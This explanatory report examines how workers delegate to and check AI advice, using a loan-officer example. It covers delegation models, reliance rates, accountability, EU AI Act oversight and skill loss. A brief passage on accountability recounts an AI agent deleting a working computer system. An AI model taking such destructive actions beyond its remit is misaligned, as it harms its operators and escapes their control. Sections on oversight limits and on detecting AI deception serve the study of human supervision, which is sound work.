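Leaving the choice to the worker creates a different problem, because she bears the effort of checking while her employer bears most of the cost of an error. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI and check the output, or delegate it without checking. She delegates with probability d and puts effort s into checking, where both lie between 0 and 1. The probability that the result is right is

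p(d, s) = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w.

Here p_w is the worker's own chance of getting the task right, p_a is the AI's, and φ(s) is the chance that she detects an AI error with effort s. The last term covers cases in which she detects an error, redoes the task and gets it right. Her utility is her gain from successes minus her losses from failures and effort. Delegating saves her the work of the task itself, but she spends effort on any checking and on redoing the task when she finds an error.

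In Huang and colleagues' numerical example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, and also bears 30% of the cost of her effort. Checking effort s has a cost of s, and φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is her checking ability. The next table applies these figures to a worker whose cost of doing the task herself is 1.35. When she checks, she chooses the effort that maximizes her utility.

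| Option | Chance of a right result | Worker's effort cost | Worker's utility | Employer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task herself | 75.0% | 1.35 | 3.150 | 7.10 |
| Delegates without checking | 65.0% | 0 | 3.100 | 4.90 |
| Delegates and checks, α = 0.20 | 68.1% | 0.38 | 3.143 | 5.58 |
| Delegates and checks, α = 0.21 | 68.6% | 0.45 | 3.161 | 5.71 |

With a checking ability of 0.20, the worker is slightly better off doing the task herself. With 0.21, she is slightly better off delegating, and the chance of a right result falls from 75% to 68.6%, even though she has no bias towards the AI and knows exactly how accurate it is. Her checking ability would have to reach about 0.38 for the employer to do as well as when she worked alone.

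The change is sudden because her utility is linear in d, so unless she is exactly indifferent, her best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the square of d, she may delegate only some of the work and the switch becomes smoother, but over-delegation remains. Checking changes more gradually in this example, because among workers who would delegate anyway, checking effort rises from zero once their ability passes a threshold.

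Some obvious remedies can make results worse. If the employer buys an AI that is right 70% of the time, the worker with ability 0.20 also delegates, and her results fall from 75% to 71%. Paying 0.2 for each unit of checking effort has opposite effects on two almost identical workers. The worker with ability 0.21 checks more, and her results improve from 68.6% to 71%, but the payment leads the worker with ability 0.20 to delegate, and her results fall from 75% to 70.5%. Huang and colleagues find that raising checking ability is usually a cheaper way to reach a required standard than making workers faster at the task, but the table suggests that a little training can lead to worse results than no training.

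At the bank, the AI is right 92% of the time and the officer 90%, so delegating to it without checking would not make her results worse than before. But the bank would miss the errors she could have caught. She also has less reason to check, because the rarer the AI's errors are, the less often a check finds one. With the payoffs unchanged, a worker for whom the task costs 2.5 would begin checking at an ability of 0.18 in the original example and 0.62 with the bank's accuracies.

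The model makes two simplifying assumptions that matter in lending. It assumes that a check never leads the worker to reject a right answer, so under-reliance cannot occur. It also assumes that after detecting an AI error, she is as likely to get the task right as on any other case. The loan officer, however, is right on 90% of all applications but on only 75% (60 of 80) of those the AI gets wrong, so the model would overstate the value of her checks.

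Huang and colleagues also haven't shown that workers behave as the model predicts. They illustrated how to estimate the model's quantities using data on one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on 17 cases when working alone and on 15 when using the AI, and took about a third less time with the AI. This fits the idea that people give up some accuracy to save effort, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

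### When quiz players let the AI answer

People can delegate well when they see results quickly. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which nine teams of experienced players (23 in total) worked with 16 AI systems over 24 games. In one type of question, the first player to buzz had to answer at once, and a wrong answer shut out the whole team. An AI teammate could buzz and answer without review, and the team's only control was to mute it for the rest of the game.

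The AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. Teams also muted up to 30% more often on topics that were hard for the AIs, such as music and spatial reasoning. They had good reason to be cautious, since 29.4% of the AIs' buzzes were wrong, compared with 20% of the players'. Gor and colleagues estimated that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. Together the teams achieved 79% of the improvement possible with perfect foresight.

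Their timing was poor, however. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came slightly too late, often after the AI had lost the team points. The remaining 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average in a game of 20, so the players gave up much more of the AI's help.

A team that muted an AI could still use its advice in another type of question, where the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs, and then gave a final answer. Teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% at the end. Always picking the better of the two AIs' answers would have given 77.6%, so the teams achieved complementarity. A team could therefore benefit from an AI's suggestions even if it did not trust the AI to decide when to answer. For the bank, this means that a system may give useful advice without being good enough to make decisions.

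The results also give a reason to test the arrangement in which an AI passes the cases it is unsure of to a person. When teams relied on the AIs' confidence scores to choose a final answer, they were right only 52.3% of the time. These scores came from systems built by different people, so scores from a single well-tested system might be more informative.

Other features of the tournament favoured cooperation. Gor and colleagues used questions designed so that people and AIs would fail on different ones. The players also learned within minutes whether an AI had been right, while the loan officer gets feedback far more slowly. The AIs were built on older models such as GPT-4.1, and a stronger system would change how much to delegate and how much the players could add.

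### One named owner or several

Someone has to be accountable for the system as a whole, regardless of who decides individual cases. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) recommends that each AI system have one documented human owner, rather than a committee, who is accountable for its performance and failures. A named owner makes it harder for each department to assume that another is dealing with a problem. The article also cites a study of clinical software in which making people accountable for their performance or accuracy reduced automation bias, the tendency to favour automated suggestions over correct contrary information. This supports holding the users of advice accountable, but does not show that having a single owner for the whole system would have the same effect.

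By contrast, Minard and Mellendorf (2026), in *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, call a single owner misguided, because AI risk arises in development, deployment and monitoring, across every part of a firm. The earlier example of the misread payslip supports them, because no single person at the bank controls all the remedies. The supplier's developers could correct the way the system reads salaries, the bank could show officers the original document, and the officer could compare the two figures if she had both.

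In *Who should own AI?*, Smith (2026) drew on a survey of 2,891 European leaders and found that accountability for complex decisions affecting people was already spread across levels and departments. She warns that sharing responsibility creates risk unless accountability is built into decision rights, performance systems and managers' authority, which she argues matters more than naming an owner. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* proposes "narrative responsibility", which replaces the search for one culprit with an account of how a failure came about and shares ownership among teams.

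A bank can combine the two positions. The head of lending, who already has to explain and correct refusals, could be the named owner, so applicants would still know whom to ask. The supplier would be responsible for reading documents accurately, and the officer for the checks she has the time and information to make.

Assigning duties to named people only works if they have the power to carry them out. In *Who's in control of your business?*, Vincze (2026) calls it "accountability theater" when a human reviewer lacks the time, training or authority to challenge an AI's answer. The same criticism would apply to an owner who could not suspend the system. Such a person risks becoming what researchers call a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

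Some proposals seem to make the AI itself answerable. BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) reports that 69% of surveyed executives agreed that holding AI agents accountable for their actions requires new approaches. In *The accountability vacuum* (AIhub, 2026), Medsker and Virmani instead trace an agent's "decision" to delete a working computer system back to the people who defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. Those choices are a better place to assign accountability, because people can change them before the next failure.

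### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

European Union law limits how a firm may divide decisions between people and AI. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. A system that refuses loans by itself would therefore need stronger measures than one that only sorts files for an officer to read. The Act introduces its duties in stages and lawmakers can move the dates, so a bank has to check which high-risk duties are in force when it installs a system.

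Effective oversight depends on what the overseer can see. Li and colleagues prove that if two cases leave the same record in a system but only one has gone wrong, no monitor that reads only that record can judge both correctly. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. In the payslip incident, the officer saw a salary of, say, 4,000 a year on her screen. The screen would have looked the same whether the applicant earned 4,000 a year or 4,000 a month, so more care or training would not have helped her tell the two apart. She needed the payslip or another source from outside the record.

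It also depends on when the check happens. An AI agent may process an application in many steps, each relying on the one before. If each step is right with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were right, then L steps are all right with probability at least p^L. To keep that guarantee at or above a target τ, a firm can allow at most

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

steps between checks, where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and a target of 50%, the limit is 13 steps. If the bank wanted a 90% guarantee, it would need a check every two steps. The formula takes p as known, and the bank would have to measure it on its own applications. Regular spacing is also not enough when one step is irreversible, so Li and colleagues would place a check before any such action. At the bank, the officer would need to see the payslip before the refusal letter goes out.

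## Keeping independent judgement when checking AI advice

The officer's check before a refusal letter goes out is useful only if she overrules the AI when it is wrong and accepts its corrections when it is right. People are often unreliable at both, and fixing one problem can make the other worse.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Checking takes effort and usually reveals nothing, since even a thorough officer would find a mistake in only about one in 12 recommendations. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite earlier research suggesting that over-reliance often reflects a rational trade-off between the effort of checking and its likely benefit. An officer with a long queue of files may therefore accept a wrong recommendation even without much trust in the AI.

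Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, also affects people who do check the AI's advice. If the officer sees "refuse" before she opens the file, she may notice a missed payment and overlook a recent promotion. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) saw the same tendency when they showed people two possible answers from an AI. Participants favoured the first answer even when the second was right.

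A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites experiments in which people who received long written explanations tended to believe the plausible ones without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends evaluating medical explanations for persuasiveness and correctness separately. It also cites a study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

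### Two rates of reliance

The bank can't measure the officer's independence by counting the recommendations she accepts, because she would have reached the same answer herself on most applications. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two rates that avoid this problem, both of which require recording the person's answer before she sees the advice.

- **Switching to right advice:** of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she adopts the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues call this relative AI reliance.
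- **Resisting wrong advice:** of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she keeps her answer. They call this relative self-reliance.

Both rates exclude cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because these cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes. The 20 applications that the officer and the AI both get wrong therefore count towards neither rate.

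Suppose the officer switches in 64 of the 80 applications where only the AI is right, and resists in 30 of the 60 where only she is right. She keeps 16 errors of her own and takes on 30 of the AI's. With the 20 shared errors, the pair makes 66, or 6.6%, which is better than either partner alone. If she resists in only 12 of the 60, she takes on 48 of the AI's errors and the total rises to 84, or 8.4%, which is still better than her own 10% but worse than the AI's 8%.

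The calculation assumes that the results of the other 860 applications, on which the partners agree, do not change. It also assumes that the officer tries as hard on her first answers as she does when working alone.

An officer who makes 84 errors follows the AI in 64 of the 80 applications where it is right and 48 of the 60 where it is wrong. Both shares are 80%, so she is no better at telling good advice from bad than someone who follows the AI at random at that rate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues for separating how often a person follows advice from how well she can distinguish good advice from bad. If the officer can't distinguish them at all, her best policy is to always follow whichever is more accurate, her own judgement or the AI. If she still follows the AI in 64 of the 80 applications where it is right, she needs to resist it in at least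 17 of the 60 where it is wrong to do better than the AI.

Schemmer and colleagues measured both rates in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. One group saw only the verdict, and the other also saw the words that had most influenced the AI. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them, and did not tell participants how accurate it was.

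People who saw only the verdict switched to right advice in 29.6% of cases and resisted wrong advice in 71.9%. They therefore followed wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as right advice. A general reluctance to change their answers explains this better than an ability to recognise wrong advice, which is how Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the 71.9%. With highlighted words, people switched to right advice more often (38.9%) and resisted wrong advice about as often (69.5%), which suggests that the highlighting helped them tell right from wrong advice a little.

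The next table applies these rates to the loan officer.

| Officer's behaviour | Switches to right advice | Resists wrong advice | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice more often than wrong | 64 of 80 | 30 of 60 | 66 |
| Follows 80% of advice, right or wrong | 64 of 80 | 12 of 60 | 84 |
| Always follows the AI | 80 of 80 | 0 of 60 | 80 |
| Like participants who saw only a verdict | 24 of 80 | 43 of 60 | 93 |
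| Like participants who also saw highlighted words | 31 of 80 | 42 of 60 | 87 |

Reluctance did the participants little harm, because the AI was no more accurate than they were on those reviews. At the bank, the same reluctance would waste most of the AI's help. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, found limited research on whether those measures are valid across fields. The bank should therefore measure the two rates on its own applications and report them separately, since a single score could hide a fall in one if the other rose.

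### A first judgement and the timing of advice

Recording the officer's answer before she sees the AI's makes both rates measurable and may also protect her judgement. Jain and colleagues cite research in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance. An officer who has already read the file can weigh the recommendation against her own reasons.

She may also become attached to her answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and Chappidi, 2022) compared giving AI help in radiology at the start of a session with giving it after a provisional decision. The participants who decided first found the AI's advice less useful. If people give late advice less weight, they will resist more of the AI's errors but also correct fewer of their own.

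The evidence does not clearly show that people are more accurate when they form their own judgement before seeing the AI's. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of human-AI teams in health care. Results were better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than in a sequential hand-off. Other experiments found gains with both orders. In the trial of general diagnosis described earlier, Everett and colleagues gave some doctors the AI's opinion before their own and others afterwards, and the two groups' average scores differed by a few points at most. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors became substantially more accurate whether they saw the AI's suggestions during their own reasoning or after it. Some who decided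 first still abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

Liu and colleagues' result is a weak reason for dropping the first judgement, because simultaneous review, as described, still includes the clinician's own assessment, and a hand-off may involve little exchange between the partners. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether independence has changed. If showing the advice earlier raised the officer's switching rate from 50% to 80% and lowered her resistance from 70% to 40%, she would correct 24 more of her own errors and accept 18 more of the AI's. The pair would make six fewer errors, but she would be worse at catching the AI's.

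The bank also has to keep the officer's first answer out of the AI's input. An AI that has seen her answer may repeat it, and she could mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports a similar influence in medicine.

The order can also matter to the people affected. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants read descriptions of medical consultations. They disliked doctors' use of diagnostic AI, but this aversion disappeared when the doctor formed an assessment before looking at the AI's. Their willingness to follow the doctor's advice changed much less.

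A bank could go further and never show the officer the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining independent human and AI judgements gave more accurate results than showing people the AI's advice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) also describes the gains from statistically combining independent judgements as well documented. The bank could have a second officer, who had seen neither the first officer's answer nor the AI's, settle the 140 disagreements. It would then pay for a second reading of 14% of its files, and the first officer would lose the chance to learn from the AI's advice.

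### Evidence that makes checking cheap

An explanation can give reasons to accept a recommendation or show the reader where to check it. In the payslip incident, the reasons might have been a paragraph on why the applicant's income was too low. A link to the salary line on the payslip would have let the officer see within seconds that the figure was monthly.

Jain and colleagues tested this difference in fact-checking. People recruited online had help from an AI that searched the web as they judged the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The key test used 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less. The AI judged only 60.5% of these correctly, and people without help did better. The researchers then gave separate groups different parts of the AI's output.

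People who saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations were right 79.3% of the time when its verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people without help. The quotations therefore helped people when the AI was right without misleading them when it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. The quotations may have been harmless because some were sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

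When the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and people shown quotations decided the rest, accuracy across all 1,918 sentences was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But in a later round, when the raters had more practice and were more accurate on their own, the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing these raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A bank that introduces such help would have to retest it as its officers gain experience.

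*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to court work. A US court can grant a default judgment to a creditor when the person sued does not respond. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in each debt case, and the files the researchers collected averaged about 55 pages. Of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, 4% had defects serious enough that it should have refused.

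The researchers built an assistant that finds relevant passages in a case file, confirms that they occur in the original documents, and writes a recommendation citing them. They randomly assigned some of 66 law students to use it, while the others worked without AI. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement, a gain of 5.3 percentage points, and 25.9% faster. The accuracy gain was largest where the answer was buried in a long file. Students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors, for example, when checking the balance owed at the time the original lender wrote off the debt.

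On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were more accurate than both students without it and the assistant alone, but their lead over the assistant was only one to three points and was not statistically significant. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but also accepted some where students without AI had judged correctly. The comparison group had no AI help, so the experiment shows the value of recommendations with citations, but not how much the citations contributed.

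Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks where a person can verify an answer faster than she can find it. This is true of the salary on a payslip, but not of the credibility of a promised pay rise. Citations show the officer which passages the AI used, but not which ones it missed.

Showing people more of an AI's reasoning affects them differently from showing them evidence. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. An AI gave everyone an overall verdict, and some participants also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical data. Those who saw the separate verdicts accepted right advice more often (74.7%, compared with 69.8%) but overruled wrong advice less often (35.8%, compared with 41.9%). Participants treated agreement between the photographs and the data as confirmation,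 but disagreement did not change their decisions.

By design, the AI was right on 75% of the cars whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. In many real systems, the AI would be right more often when the verdicts agreed, so people could reasonably give agreement some weight. The bank could check its own records to see whether agreement predicts accuracy before showing it to the officer.

Including examples in explanations can involve a similar trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched to right advice more often when explanations included examples than when they listed only influential features, but they resisted wrong advice less than people who had no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on the AI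 more, while people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. These are correlations, so they don't show whether looking at evidence makes people more independent or whether independent people are more inclined to look at it.

### Several answers and stated uncertainty

Showing people more than one possible answer might weaken anchoring. Xu and colleagues tested this on 122 questions about which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence. One group answered without help, and another saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Accuracy was 28.4% without help and 38.3% with the two answers, just above the model's own 37.7%.

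Most of the gain came from questions that the model itself answered correctly, where showing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. On the questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues interpret this contrast as over-reliance. But people did not become less accurate where the model was wrong, so the result is better evidence that the second answer gave them little help than that the method harmed their judgement. The participants were also not experts in the subjects they were asked about. An expert, such as a loan officer assessing a loan, might make better use of a second answer.

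For a yes-or-no decision such as hers, the two answers would be a case for granting the loan and a case for refusing it. Jain and colleagues tried something similar in their fact-checking experiments, where one AI text argued that a sentence was accurate and another argued that it was not. People who saw both texts showed no sign of over-reliance, but the texts also did not help them when the AI's verdict was right. Participants may have ignored the texts.

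Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into smaller ones and pass the doubtful ones to people. This helped on some tasks, but not on judging whether an AI in a conversation was deceiving someone. On that task, the model's questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and never about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. An officer who checked only the points her AI had marked as doubtful would risk the same failure, since the AI might have marked nothing on the misread payslip.

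An AI can also state how unsure it is. According to research that Jain and colleagues cite, doing this in words may work better than giving a number, and asking people how confident they are themselves can help. In Jain and colleagues' own experiments, people who saw a wrong verdict with a confidence score did significantly worse than people without help, while people who saw only the wrong verdict did not. The scores were fairly accurate, and were low for the sentences with wrong verdicts. The difference between the two groups may be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that a low score alone will make people check.

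An AI's stated confidence can help only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. In Xu and colleagues' deception tests, the model's confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. For the loan officer, a specific warning such as "the payslip does not show the pay period clearly" might be more useful than "65% confident", because she would know what to check.

### When people reject good advice

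Under-reliance can be as harmful as over-reliance. In the loan example, each ten-percentage-point fall in the switching rate adds eight errors, and the same fall in resistance adds six. Even the officer who made 84 errors and accepted most wrong advice did worse than the AI because she rejected right advice in 16 applications and wrong advice in only 12. In any pair that chooses between two answers and does worse than its AI, the person must likewise have rejected right advice more often than wrong advice.

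The participants who judged used cars, for example, overruled the AI in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those decisions rejected correct advice. Their accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9% across the four versions of the display, although accepting every AI verdict would have given 75%. In the kidney trial described earlier, the clinicians' switching rate was 48%. *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare diseases, found that doctors improved substantially with a specialised AI but remained less accurate than the AI alone.

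Seeing an AI fail makes people less willing to use it later. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five went wrong. Participants could then bid for a chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. This gave participants a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

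The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often for them as in the demonstration, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Judging by their bids, people who had seen the most reliable version undervalued it most. Some of the gap between the bids and these values may reflect a dislike of risk or participants' doubts about their ability to write instructions for the tool, so it is not a direct measure of under-reliance.

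*Adjust for Trust* proposes giving people supporting explanations only when their trust in the AI is low, on the theory that this would reduce under-reliance without increasing over-reliance as much. The system would have to estimate the officer's trust correctly, and an explanation that overcomes unjustified doubt can also overcome justified doubt. Feedback on outcomes would give her a better basis for deciding when to doubt the AI, but the bank can supply only part of it. Past applications with known outcomes could provide some of the rest. If her training included only the AI's mistakes, she might learn where it fails but reject more of its good advice, so she would also need to see how often it had been right on similar applications.

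## How people change with repeated AI use

An officer who learns how her cases turned out can discover which of the AI's recommendations to doubt. Few participants had that chance in the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-examined, so most of those results describe people who had barely begun to adapt. Over months of use, the officer may learn where the AI fails, and she may also start to judge applications as the AI does or lose skills she no longer practises.

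### Learning where the AI fails

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tracked this learning one judgement at a time. They gave 200 people 50 rounds of a task. In each round, coloured dots moved on a screen for a second, then an AI named the colour with the most dots and stated its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and learned the answer immediately. There were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so participants could beat chance only by working out how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time, and its confidence followed one of four patterns.

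| AI's stated confidence | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

In the standard group, participants accepted 48% of the AI's wrong answers at first and 18% by the end. Their acceptance of its right answers rose from 72% to 90%, so they had not simply become more suspicious. Participants found the reversed pattern much harder. Over the last 20 rounds, 44% of participants in that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

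Li and Steyvers explain the learning with two quantities, a person's baseline trust b and her sensitivity w to the AI's confidence. When the AI states confidence c, she estimates the chance v that it is right by

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c)).

She then sees the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both quantities in proportion to her error:

b → b + α_b(g − v)

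w → w + α_w(g − v) · log(c / (1 − c)).

The learning rates for trust (α_b) and sensitivity (α_w) can differ between right and wrong answers. With the average starting values, b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, a person treats a stated confidence of 90% as 89%. If the AI then turns out to be wrong, b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59 at the rates Li and Steyvers estimated for people with an overconfident AI (0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity), and the person treats the next 90% as 82%. The model correctly predicted 75% of participants' judgements, compared with 50% for guessing.

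The loan officer would learn more slowly. Participants saw about 25 AI errors in 50 rounds, but she would have to process more than 300 applications to encounter that many, and would learn about some of them years later or never. However, she can read the file and form her own view, which participants could not do.

People also learn some AI weaknesses more easily than others. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), online workers checked objects on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting right advice, lost 16 for accepting wrong advice, and neither earned nor lost anything for overruling Marvin. For one worker, Marvin always failed on small circles. She learned to overrule it on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour didn't matter. Workers scored higher when all of Marvin's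 failures shared one combination of two features than when the failures were split between two such combinations. By the same logic, the officer could more easily learn that the AI misjudges self-employed applicants than remember 80 errors with little in common.

People may also see whether an AI was right without changing their opinion of it. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After learning whether the AI had been right, participants stated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, their estimate did not change. When it did, it changed by about as much as a standard statistical benchmark implied.

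That is weaker evidence of a failure to learn than it seems. The benchmark treats a person's initial belief as if it rested on earlier observations, often ten of them. With ten, someone who starts at 92% should move only to 92.7% after a right answer, which rounding could hide, but to 83.6% after a wrong one. Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged report does not prove an unchanged belief. They also found that reports changed more often the further the outcome was from what the person expected, so the officer may learn more from a surprising failure than from a long run of successes.

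### Losing separate knowledge

The officer improves on the AI only where she knows something it does not. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) call this "unique human knowledge" in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*. They studied how AI advice affects it, using a mathematical model, experiments with people, and a simulation based on the experimental data. People who received the advice became more accurate individually, but their answers became more alike and their unique knowledge shrank. In the simulation, groups of people with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it.

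Both results can hold because a group gains from combining answers only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three officers each err on 10% of applications, independently. Their majority vote errs on only 2.8%. If all three adopt the AI's answers, each officer's error rate falls to 8%, but the majority vote's error rate rises to 8%.

The same can happen to the bank's single officer. In the next table, the AI makes its original 80 errors throughout. The middle column shows an officer who has come to judge the way the AI does, and the last column shows one whose skill has faded.

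| Applications out of 1,000 | At the start | Judges more like the AI | Loses skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 840 | 890 | 840 |
| Only the officer right | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Only the AI right | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| **Officer's errors when working alone** | 100 | 80 | 130 |
| **Fewest errors possible by choosing** | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| **Pair's errors** | 66 | 71 | 81 |

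In both later columns, the cases that only the officer gets right fall from 60 to 30, and the cases that both get wrong rise from 20 to 50. The pair's lowest possible error rate therefore rises from 2% to 5%, although the AI is unchanged. The last row assumes that she still switches to right advice 80% of the time and resists wrong advice half the time, as in the earlier example. An officer who judges more like the AI makes 20 fewer errors when working alone, but the pair makes five more. If the bank tested only her solo accuracy, it would conclude that working with the AI had been good for her and miss the pair's extra errors.

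Fügener and colleagues suggest personalising the advice to preserve differences between people, and report that this worked well for both individuals and groups. For the bank, that might mean showing an officer the AI's answer mainly on the kinds of application she tends to get wrong. To identify these, the bank would need a record of judgements she made without seeing the AI's answer.

### Skills that fade without practice

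The most direct evidence on skill loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The centres then switched it on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

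The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study compared the periods before and after without randomisation, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations almost doubled. The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern could arise by chance if the earlier period was unusually good. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical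 reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study, and lists time trends, patient mix and season as other possible explanations.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

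| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last periods. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappears once the analysis accounts for differences between individual doctors, some of whom performed few examinations in the last period. The study doesn't rule out a decline among the experienced doctors, because the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall found in Poland.

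The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may fade once the AI is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI much, since it did not raise their detection rate. The studies also counted different growths, and the Norwegian measure would miss a decline in finding the smallest ones.

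Other studies suggest that people can learn from using AI. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection held steady over three years of AI use. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that work, calls the result reassuring, but the doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later performed better independently than those who had trained conventionally. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* reports a similar benefit for trainees who practised stitching kidney wounds while an AI displayed an expert's movements. They continued to outperform a control group in three test sessions without guidance.

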